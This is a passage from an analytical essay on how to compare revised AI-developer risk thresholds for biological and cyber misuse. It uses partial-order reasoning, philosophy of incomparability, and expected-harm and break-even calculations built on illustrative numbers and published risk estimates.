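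The argument doesn't require every model to stay within the ratio limit. M4 exceeds it with a ratio of 500, but neither threshold catches M4, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Weak models will often exceed the limit too, because a model that gives no help leaves experts with the skills they already had and novices with almost none. The argument only needs to show that no model enables experts to cause 1,000,000 deaths while leaving novices unable to cause 10,000.

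Even the narrower claim has to cover future models. No company has built anything like M1, which is some evidence for the claim, but the ranking would no longer hold if one did. A ranking from the product order is more reliable because it assumes only that skill helps and that smaller harms are easier to cause.

### What evidence could support the limit

One kind of evidence that two thresholds can be ranked is that models more useful to experts also tend to be more useful to novices. If this held for every model, all models would fall on a single scale, and the old and new thresholds could always be ranked, even after a mixed change. The threshold that models reached first would be stricter, unless the same models triggered both, in which case the two would be equally strict.

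Benchmark scores come fairly close to this pattern. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations of leading models with scores on all twelve benchmarks from one public leaderboard. Each configuration was a model at a particular reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

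But a correlation allows exceptions, and one exception like M1 is enough to break the ranking. Zhu also found that several dimensions predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted the data best. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge, although some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models. About half of the variation along Zhu's main dimension is associated with release date, as one would expect if newer general-purpose models are better at nearly everything. That makes it weaker evidence about a model trained for a single purpose. Even with a perfect single scale, we still wouldn't know which threshold comes first on it, because these benchmarks don't measure what a novice or an expert could do with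 a model's help.

Experiments with people address the question more directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems relevant to biosecurity, some with access to several AI models and some with only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the gap between novices and experts has closed. The limit concerns what experts and novices can each do with the same model, and the study tested only novices with AI. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so novices were evidently leaving some of the models' ability unused, and experts might leave less.

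In the laboratory, novices did much worse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without completed a series of tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and there were signs that AI helped novices start tasks and get further through them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model, which suggests that they lacked the hands-on skill people learn by watching. Experts already have that skill, so if it is the main obstacle, a model could help them a great deal while novices remained stuck, as with M1.

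Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the gap may have changed in either direction. A direct test would give the same current model to experts and novices and compare each group with a control group. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early study of biology experts and students, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Even a large modern version would measure only task performance, and converting that into a ratio of deaths would require assumptions about how task performance affects the size of an attack.

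Specialised tools are the clearest reason to doubt the limit. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes language models, which mainly lower barriers for people without expertise, from biological design tools, which extend what sophisticated actors can do. The language models it describes resemble M2, and the design tools resemble M1. A developer whose policy covered only general-purpose chatbots would therefore have a better case for the limit than a regulator whose rule covered both kinds of tool. Developers have begun adding chat interfaces to design tools, which may blur the distinction and could bring novices closer to experts, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) the effect on novices compared with experts is unclear. On present evidence, it is best to say only that the new threshold is stricter if models like M1 can't be built.

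### Why incomparable thresholds are not equally strict

If neither threshold is stricter than the other, that doesn't mean that they are equally strict or that the revision made no difference. Lowering the death toll in the new threshold from 10,000 to 9,000 would make it stricter, because it would also catch a model with which novices could kill 9,500 people. If the old and new thresholds were equally strict, this lowered version would also be stricter than the old one. But it isn't, because it still misses M1, which the old threshold catches.

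Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it and Joseph Raz with using it later. In Raz's example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Slightly improving the legal career doesn't seem to make it better than the musical one. If the two had been exactly equal, any improvement to the legal career would have made it the better one. Chang's own version compares a corporate lawyer with a philosopher and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

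One objection is that we may be ignorant of which option is better. Perhaps the legal career is a little worse than the musical one, and $1,000 isn't enough to close a gap we can't see. Chang replies that ignorance is a poor explanation in some cases, such as whether coffee tastes better to you than tea, because you are the authority on your own tastes. The objection is even easier to answer for thresholds, because "stricter" is defined in terms of trigger sets, and M1 and M2 settle the question without relying on intuition.

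The objection is much stronger if the question is which threshold protects people better. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) points out that things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but comparable in market value. Likewise, two thresholds that are incomparable in what they catch may be comparable in how much harm they would prevent. One may well prevent more harm, even if nobody yet knows which.

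Chang also argues that items can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly worse than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with the worst sculptor, and a small difference in one respect surely can't make two comparable things incomparable. So Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

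That principle about small differences is false for strictness. A threshold set at an expert team killing 1,000,000 people is stricter than one set at a novice killing 1,000,000. But if the novice's figure drops by one death, to 999,999, the two become incomparable. The novice threshold now catches a model that lets everyone kill exactly 999,999 people, which the expert threshold misses, and the expert threshold still catches M1. So the argument for parity doesn't carry over to trigger sets, even if it works for careers and composers.

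Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that apparent incomparability is really vagueness. Real thresholds are often vague. If the new threshold covered models that "significantly help" novices, it might be neither true nor false that M2 meets it. But better drafting could remove that vagueness, whereas the conflict between M1 and M2 arises even with exact numbers.

### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

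The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that a partial ranking can still guide choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the distinction he draws between optimizing and maximizing. An optimal option is at least as good as every alternative. A maximal option is one that no alternative beats. Suppose a developer wants the strictest threshold it can get and must choose between the old threshold, the new one and the one at the bottom of the diamond. It has no optimal choice, because it can't rank old against new. It can still rule out the bottom threshold, and the remaining two are both maximal. If the top threshold were available, that would be optimal. (Strictness isn't all that a developer should care about, of course, since a threshold that catches harmless models has costs.)

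Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, stresses that people sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, argues for allowing incomplete preferences in collective decisions too. Chang disagrees with him about what justifies a choice. She thinks there must be some positive relation between the options, such as one being better or the two being on a par, and that it isn't enough for neither to be worse.

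Sen's rule also has a practical weakness, because a series of permissible choices can end in a plainly worse threshold. Suppose the developer moves from the old threshold to the new one, and a year later to a third, which covers any model with which an expert team could kill 2,000,000 people. The second and third thresholds are incomparable, since only the third covers a model with which experts could kill 2,000,000 people and novices 100, and only the second covers M2. But the third is laxer than the first, because both name an expert team and the third requires twice as many deaths. The two revisions together were therefore a plain loosening, although neither was on its own. Anyone following a policy through many versions should compare each version with all earlier ones, not just the most recent.

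### Partial rankings as agreement

An incomplete ranking can also be seen as the set of comparisons on which several complete rankings agree. In the table, one person ranks the diamond's four thresholds by death toll and uses the actor only to break ties, while another does the reverse. Rank 1 is the strictest.

| Threshold | Death toll first | Actor first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert team, 10,000 deaths | 1 | 1 |
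| Novice, 10,000 deaths (new) | 2 | 3 |
| Expert team, 1,000,000 deaths (old) | 3 | 2 |
| Novice, 1,000,000 deaths | 4 | 4 |

The two people agree about every pair except old and new. The comparisons they agree on are exactly the product order. With three axes, three such rankings are enough to recover it, one giving priority to each axis.

Economists have shown that this works in many other cases. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, proved that many incomplete rankings can be represented by giving each option a list of scores instead of a single score. One option ranks at least as high as another if it scores at least as high on every item in the list. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that such a representation exists under surprisingly weak conditions unless the list has to be finite. Candeal,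 in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, worked out when a finite list is enough and connected the answer to order dimension, a concept from 1941. The dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings whose agreement reproduces it, which is two for the diamond.

In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a related theorem about preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They kept the standard axioms of expected utility theory except the requirement that a person be able to rank every pair of lotteries. Under a technical condition that any finite list of outcomes satisfies, such preferences correspond to a set of utility functions, each assigning a value to every outcome. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when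 its average value is at least as high under every function in the set.

Thresholds affect risks of this kind because the models they miss expose people to various death tolls with various probabilities. Two people might agree on all the probabilities but disagree about whether 1,000,000 deaths are 100 times as bad as 10,000 or more than 100 times as bad. They can still endorse every comparison on which both views agree. The same method works when people disagree about the probabilities. But the theorems don't show that anyone holds these complete rankings, or that the rankings are reasonable. In the diamond, for instance, few people would let the smallest difference in death toll outweigh any difference in actor.

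### What a verdict has to add

The obvious complaint about partial orders is that they give no answer where people most want one, when a revision tightens some axes and loosens others. A revision that only loosens is easy to judge without much help. If a revision moved all three axes, the product order would rank only two of the eight possible combinations, those where every axis moves in the same direction. With five axes, it would rank two of 32. The example with 999,999 deaths is a worse problem, because a trivial edit there removed a clear ranking.

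This is a fair complaint against stopping at the product order. To conclude that the new threshold protects better, someone must either show that models like M1 won't exist or argue that missing M1 matters less than catching M2. Experiments with experts and novices could help answer the first question. The second depends on how likely each model is to lead to an attack and how bad the attack would be. A developer that calls a mixed change "stricter" has taken a position on at least one of these questions, and outsiders can ask which.

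A regulator may have to decide on a revision before knowing whether it is stricter overall, and the outcome then depends on its default rule. A rule that blocks only plainly laxer revisions would allow the move from the old threshold to the new one, while a rule that approves only plainly stricter revisions would block it. The first rule would also allow the later move to an expert team and 2,000,000 deaths, unless the regulator checked that version against the original.

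## Can expected harm settle the comparison?

The old and new thresholds in the diamond example can't be ranked by their trigger sets, because only the old one catches M1, which mainly helps expert teams, and only the new one catches M2, which is much more useful to novices. But each threshold leaves some amount of harm unprevented, and amounts can always be ranked. Estimating them requires judging how likely each model is and how many people would die if a developer released it without safeguards.

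### Residual harm

A model's expected harm is the sum of the harms it could lead to, each multiplied by its probability. A threshold's residual harm is the expected harm from the models that it fails to catch. Let b(m) be the chance that someone builds model m, and let H(m) be the number of deaths a year to expect from m if it has no safeguards. The residual harm of threshold T is then

R(T) = the sum of b(m) × H(m) over all models m that T misses.

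This definition assumes that safeguards prevent all harm from the models that T catches, which is too optimistic but makes the calculation easier to follow.

To find the effect of a revision, subtract R(old) from R(new). Models that both thresholds catch appear in neither sum. Models that both miss appear in both sums with the same value, so they cancel. That leaves only the models on which the thresholds disagree:

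R(new) − R(old) equals the sum of b(m) × H(m) over models that only the old threshold catches, minus the same sum over models that only the new threshold catches.

The change in residual harm is the expected harm from the models the revision newly lets through, minus the expected harm from the models it newly catches. A negative result means the revision reduced residual harm.

The most dangerous models may not affect the comparison. M3 would let an expert team kill 5,000,000 people, far more than any other model in the example, but both thresholds cover it, so nobody needs to estimate how likely such an attack is.

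Expected harm also agrees with any ranking that trigger sets already provide. A stricter threshold catches every model the original caught, so residual harm can't rise, whatever estimates people use. (The exception is a model that prevents more harm than it causes, for instance by helping defenders, since restricting it could lead to deaths.) People need estimates only when the thresholds are incomparable.

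### The calculation for M1 and M2

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that expert teams make 0.2 attempts a year (one every five years) and succeed 5% of the time, while novices make 10 attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time. Each success kills as many people as the model allows that actor to kill. These success rates are lower than the 10% in the two thresholds because police may stop real attempts or attackers may abandon them, whereas the 10% assumes the actor carries on undisturbed.

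| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from expert teams | 0.2 × 5% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | 0.2 × 5% × 100,000 = 1,000 |
| Deaths a year from novices | 10 × 2% × 100 = 20 | 10 × 2% × 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, H | 10,020 | 3,000 |
| Chance that someone builds it, b | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| b × H | 1,002 | 1,200 |

By expected harm, the new threshold is slightly stricter. It lets M1 through and catches M2, so residual harm changes by 1,002 − 1,200 = −198 deaths a year. Although M1 is more than three times as dangerous as M2, M2 contributes more expected harm because it is four times as likely.

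The verdict flips if M2 is less than about 3.3 times as likely as M1 (10,020 / 3,000 = 3.34). If M1's chance stays at 0.1, for example, M2's has to be at least 0.334 for the verdict to hold. The verdict also flips if expert teams make more than about 0.27 attempts a year, which is one every three and three-quarter years instead of one every five. Nobody can estimate the frequency of such rare attacks that precisely.

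If every death toll in the table were ten times too high, the new threshold would still come out ahead, because the result depends only on how M1 compares with M2. Errors about one kind of actor matter more. Expert teams account for nearly all of M1's expected deaths but only a third of M2's, so overestimating the deaths they would cause makes the old threshold look better than it is.

The figures are also averages. M1's 10,000 deaths a year from expert teams are the average from a 1% chance each year that a million people die, and some people would give such a catastrophe extra weight.

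### Relaxing the assumptions

Suppose that safeguards prevent only 80% of the harm from the models they cover. The new threshold's advantage then shrinks from 198 deaths a year to about 158. Safeguards that are equally weak for both models reduce the difference between the thresholds but can't change which threshold prevents more deaths.

Safeguards can change which threshold is ahead if they work better against some attackers than others. Suppose they stop 90% of the harm from novices but only 50% from expert teams, who are better at getting round them. Allowing for how likely each model is, catching M1 would prevent about 502 deaths a year and catching M2 would prevent 920, so the new threshold's lead would grow. If safeguards instead stopped 90% of the harm from expert teams and 50% from novices, perhaps because a developer can vet a few specialist customers more carefully than millions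 of ordinary ones, the figures would be 901 and 760, and the old threshold would be ahead.

M3 cancels out only if the revision leaves the safeguards unchanged. At the same attack rates, M3 would cause 60,000 deaths a year without safeguards. If it has a 20% chance of existing, and the developer also weakens its safeguards so that they prevent 85% of the harm instead of 90%, M3 alone would add 600 expected deaths a year, about three times the 198 that the new trigger prevents.

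Attackers can also switch between models. Both thresholds miss M4, so if it exists, it is available without safeguards, and an expert team that couldn't use M1 would turn to M4 and could still kill 50,000 people. Letting M1 through therefore adds 9,500 deaths a year to those from M4, rather than 10,020, and letting M2 through adds 2,480 rather than 3,000. The break-even ratio rises from 3.3 to 3.8, and the new threshold's advantage falls to 42 deaths a year. For the same reason, H should leave out deaths that would have happened without any AI model.

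Finally, developers may respond to the threshold itself. Without the expert clause, a specialised tool like M1 no longer needs safeguards, so it is cheaper to release. If that raised its chance of release from 0.1 to 0.15, the new threshold would let through 1,503 expected deaths a year, more than the 1,200 it catches.

### Estimating deaths from biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how someone might estimate H from the results of capability tests. The study, published by the research organisation GovAI, covers one kind of attack, in which a lone person or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six factors:

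- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money for equipment
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where they have to get past the police and companies that screen DNA orders
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
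- the number of deaths if it did.

Righetti then asks how these factors would change if an AI model passed two tests. A model passes the first if a randomised trial finds that it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It passes the second if graduates use it to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges gives an average score of 7 out of 9. Righetti estimates that if a model passed both and nobody took further precautions, the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (the 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the study and made their own estimates, the median of which was 8,000 deaths a year.

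The estimates also support giving novices a lot of weight on the actor axis, as the new threshold in the example does. Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of laboratory biologists with doctorates who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%, and raise the share of science graduates who could from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that these capable graduates would become twice as likely to try. If we multiply the central values and ignore the police and DNA screening, biologists with doctorates go from making about half of the attempts by capable attackers without AI to about a tenth with it, while graduates make about 70% with it.

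However, it is little help in judging M1, because Righetti's model leaves out states and organised expert teams. It does suggest that the severity axis matters a great deal. Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if AI also helped attackers find new viruses with epidemic potential. That increase is three times as large as the one from passing the other two tests. But the factors multiply, so its size partly depends on attackers already having the other help.

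Righetti's central figures are medians, which can mislead when the range is lopsided. An expected-harm comparison needs the mean, because the mean fully includes a small chance of an enormous death toll. The median here is 14,000 deaths and the range is 1,200 to 305,000, so the mean could easily be several times higher than the median. Comparing two thresholds by median deaths would favour whichever misses the models with the more extreme risks.

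Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the overall probability directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several of these capabilities.

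| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance without the AI capabilities | Yearly chance with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Reviewers of Righetti | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Any human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

All three estimates imply that the risk would grow five to seven times, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Righetti used the institute's survey as one of the inputs. The survey also doesn't fully estimate expected deaths. An extra 1.2% chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, but the total could be far higher if many of the epidemics killed millions.

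The institute's findings about safeguards are relevant to the assumption that catching a model removes its harm. According to its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts thought that two measures together would bring the risk back close to the baseline. One was to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against users who try to get round their safeguards. The other was for major economies to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. A developer's threshold can trigger the measures on models but not the legal requirement, so the developer's own safeguards may not be enough.

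### Estimating losses from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so researchers have more data on them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of particular attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state-backed groups. SaferAI, the research organisation that produced the work, describes its general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

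Each of the nine models multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The researchers estimated these factors for attackers without AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

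Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for a scenario involving ransomware attacks on smaller companies, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for this scenario alone. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and had one human expert check the answers for implausible values. They combined the estimates by running many simulations, each drawing values from the ranges the experts had given.

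In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimates fell. The method caused part of the fall, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed the extreme losses that had raised the average.

Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-skilled attackers more than highly skilled ones, or the reverse. So when a mixed change alters which actors a threshold names, there is no general rule for whether naming experts or novices would prevent more harm, because it depends on the type of attack.

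Human and simulated experts can produce very different estimates of the same risk. In the comparison, their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were often much lower, by as much as 70%. Multiplying these estimates together compounded the differences, so the estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now, and publish them to help experts identify their disagreements.

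These studies estimate how much harm would follow if a model had certain capabilities, but not b, the chance that someone builds a particular kind of model. Experts may be poor at predicting when models will gain those capabilities. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study didn't expect AI to surpass human performance on the virology test until after 2030, although a test showed that it already had. A developer comparing two of its own thresholds is better placed to estimate b, because it knows what models it plans to train. It can also consider whether M1 would result from general progress or require a deliberate effort to build a specialised tool.

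### Should expected harm decide where a threshold goes?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for using estimates of harm to help set the conditions that trigger safeguards. They call conditions such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's "capability thresholds". They use "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself, such as a maximum number of expected deaths a year, though "harm limit" is a less confusing name.

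They suggest first choosing a harm limit, then modelling how AI capabilities could lead to harm, and then finding the capability level at which estimated harm would exceed the limit without extra safeguards. The developer would set its capability threshold there. If it later revised the threshold, outsiders could ask whether the new version still kept estimated harm within the limit, even if one axis had tightened and another had loosened.

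They argue that expected harm gives different risks a common unit. Without one, a developer might require costly safeguards against a small biological risk while accepting a much larger cyber risk. They also point out that once a company has an attractive model to release, a limit chosen in advance makes it harder to decide that the model's risk is acceptable after all. And they think developers have focused too much on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and too little on how likely it is to do so, which can make thresholds too restrictive.

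The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. A harm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors, with different people estimating different steps of an attack so that no one can steer the result. They accept that the estimates are still too uncertain for harm limits to determine decisions, and conclude that for now the limits should inform capability thresholds alongside other considerations, such as expert judgment and principles of safe design.

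In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use expected harm to compare different companies' thresholds. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, and subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and can be higher if the weights are released. This adjustment could change the verdict on M1 and M2. If M1 was a specialised tool that only a few vetted laboratories could use, with a quarter of the exposure of a public model, its contribution would fall from 1,002 expected deaths a year to about 250.

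For cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion in harm a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration. Their starting point, $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses without AI, could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also set the benefits of AI for defenders at zero. Still, they argue that across the whole range, public access to such a model without strong safeguards would add more than $1 billion in expected harm a year.

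About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. Most of these attacks would not come close to a catastrophe on their own. If a developer compared two cyber thresholds by total expected harm, it might therefore choose the one that better prevented fraud, even though both were supposed to prevent disasters. It could avoid this by counting only attacks above its severity floor. But then a revision that moved the floor would also change which harms counted, so the developer would need to choose one floor for comparing both versions.

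Anterola and colleagues could not produce an equivalent estimate for biological attacks, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are no observed success rates to check it against. Their model divides an attack into steps that all have to succeed, so the whole attack is no more likely to succeed than its hardest step. Help with planning may therefore make little difference if the laboratory work remains too difficult. But attackers often have several ways to obtain or release a pathogen, and a calculation that considers only one route will underestimate their chances.

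Even for cyber risk, the researchers base their proposed threshold on capability rather than on the dollar estimate. A model meets their lowest threshold when it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in at least some trials. They say this threshold would be justified even if the harm figures changed, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. This follows the advice of Koessler and colleagues fairly closely, since the estimate helps explain why the capability matters but doesn't determine where the threshold is set.

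Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), several of them from SaferAI, drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They write that there is no consensus on how to build these models, and that different designs make results hard to compare. They also criticize the common assumption that the inputs are independent. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related, and some probably are. For instance, if M2 made novices twice as likely to succeed, more of them might try. If attempts doubled too, deaths caused by novices would rise from 2,000 a year to 8,000, rather than the 4,000 expected if attempts stayed the same. The authors also expect baselines to become harder to measure, because as attackers adopt AI for routine work, fewer attacks will show what they could do without it.

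### Google DeepMind's expected-harm thresholds

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes expected harm in its thresholds. A model reaches the main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help, in certain "reference scenarios", to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber threshold and an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation use the same phrase about harm, though the cyber threshold doesn't name an actor. In a footnote, the framework defines "additional" as compared with a baseline without generative AI.

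This wording has an advantage over a list of separate requirements because, in principle, it weighs the actors' chances of success against the size of the harm. A model could meet it by making a moderate attack very likely or a huge attack slightly more likely. It also has a clearer baseline than many other thresholds.

But "expected harm at severe scale" could mean either that the expected harm is itself severe or that the model adds some expected harm from events that would be severe if they happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths, and a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The model adds 100 expected deaths a year, so it falls below the threshold on the first reading but meets it on the second, because the attack would be severe. Righetti's study involves a similar choice, because it compares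 an average of about $100 billion in damage a year with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That average comes from a small chance of a much larger disaster.

The threshold sentences also don't specify the period over which to count the harm, how many people might attempt an attack, or how large the increase has to be. With M2, the expected deaths caused by novices are 2,000 over one year but 20,000 over ten. Both figures would double if 20 novices a year tried instead of 10. Two evaluators who agreed about a model's abilities could therefore disagree about whether it met the threshold.

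In practice, Google DeepMind says it uses "early warning evaluations" to test how close a model's capabilities are to each threshold, and experts help interpret the results. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The framework doesn't require a published estimate of expected deaths or financial losses, so the phrase is more a description of what the company is worried about than a calculation outsiders could repeat.

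The baseline also changes once a model has met a threshold. The company then decides whether to release the model by judging whether safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". It may consider whether similar models are already public with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. So it compares the model with a world without generative AI when deciding whether the threshold applies, but can compare it with other companies' models when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. Koessler and colleagues warned about the second comparison because each company could justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the others.

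*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on the harm that would result. Google DeepMind's threshold can therefore shift even if its wording stays the same. If the company came to believe that there were half as many potential attackers, some models would no longer meet the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. To tell whether the threshold had become stricter or laxer, outsiders would need to see the estimates behind that judgment as well as the text.

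## What can be concluded when the estimates are disputed?

The earlier calculation used made-up numbers, and with them the new threshold was better than the old one by 198 expected deaths a year. A critic could accept the method but reject almost every number. Some conclusions can still hold, because people who disagree about an estimate may agree that it is above or below the value at which the conclusion would change.

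### Break-even analysis

Regulators often know what a rule will cost but not how much good it will do. Sunstein (2014), a legal scholar, describes in *The Limits of Quantification* how agencies can then use break-even analysis, which means working out how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $100 million a year and the agency values each death prevented at $10 million. The rule breaks even if it prevents ten deaths a year, so an official who can't tell whether it would prevent 30 or 300 can still approve it. Sunstein thinks cost-benefit analysis is the best available way to capture the human consequences of regulation, despite serious limitations, and break-even analysis lets agencies keep using it when a number is missing. OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the US government's primer for agencies, has a separate step for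 benefits and costs that they can't quantify.

The same procedure works for a mixed change. An assessor picks the most disputed input, holds the others fixed, finds the value at which the verdict changes, and checks whether the evidence shows which side of that value the true one is on. If the dispute is about how likely M1 and M2 are, the verdict changes when M2 is about 3.3 times as likely as M1, so the assessor doesn't have to decide whether M2's chance is 20% or 60%. A developer that plans several general-purpose models and no specialised biology tools might be confident that the ratio is well above 3.3. If credible estimates of the ratio range from two to eight, the assessor can't reach a verdict but knows which question to research.

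In the table, only the number of attempts by expert teams changes. Holding the other inputs fixed is a problem because they may be uncertain too.

| Attempts a year by expert teams | Expected deaths a year from M1 | Expected deaths a year from M2 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,520 | 2,250 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 10,020 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50,020 | 7,000 | 7.1 |

Someone who is sure that M2 is five times as likely as M1 would favour the new threshold in the first two rows and the old one in the third, a difference readers would miss if the report quoted only "3.3".

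In this example, though, the break-even ratio can't exceed ten if attackers try as often and succeed as often with either model. M1 lets an expert team kill ten times as many people as M2 does, and it lets a novice kill far fewer, so M1 can't cause more than ten times as many expected deaths as M2, whatever the attack rates are. If M2 is more than ten times as likely as M1, the new threshold does better on expected deaths. That conclusion requires stronger evidence about which models developers will build, but no evidence about how often anyone will attack.

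### Agreement across a set of estimates

Another approach is to collect several complete sets of estimates and accept a verdict only if it holds under all of them. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of this kind in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), in which a decision-maker has a set of beliefs about the probabilities and prefers one option to another only if its expected result is better under every belief. The title refers to Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't.

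The table applies the rule to four assessors with invented estimates. All of them accept the earlier figures for novices and for success rates.

| Assessor | Chance of M1 | Chance of M2 | Expert attempts a year | Expected deaths a year newly let through | Expected deaths a year newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1,002 | 1,200 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 501 | 1,200 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,252 | 1,625 |
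| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2,002 | 1,600 |

A, B and C disagree about the size of the benefit, but they all find that the new threshold catches more expected harm than it lets through. If we use only their estimates, the new threshold counts as stricter by expected harm. Adding D's estimate makes the two thresholds incomparable again, even though D differs from A only in expecting two expert attempts every five years instead of one.

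With a single estimate, we can rank every pair of thresholds. As we add estimates to the set, we can rank fewer pairs. If the set contains every possible estimate, the only rankings left are those that follow from the trigger sets alone. For any other pair, one estimate will put nearly all the danger in a model that the new threshold misses, and another will put it in a model that the old one misses. The result therefore depends on who chooses the set. A developer could leave D out as an eccentric, and a critic could find someone like D for almost any revision.

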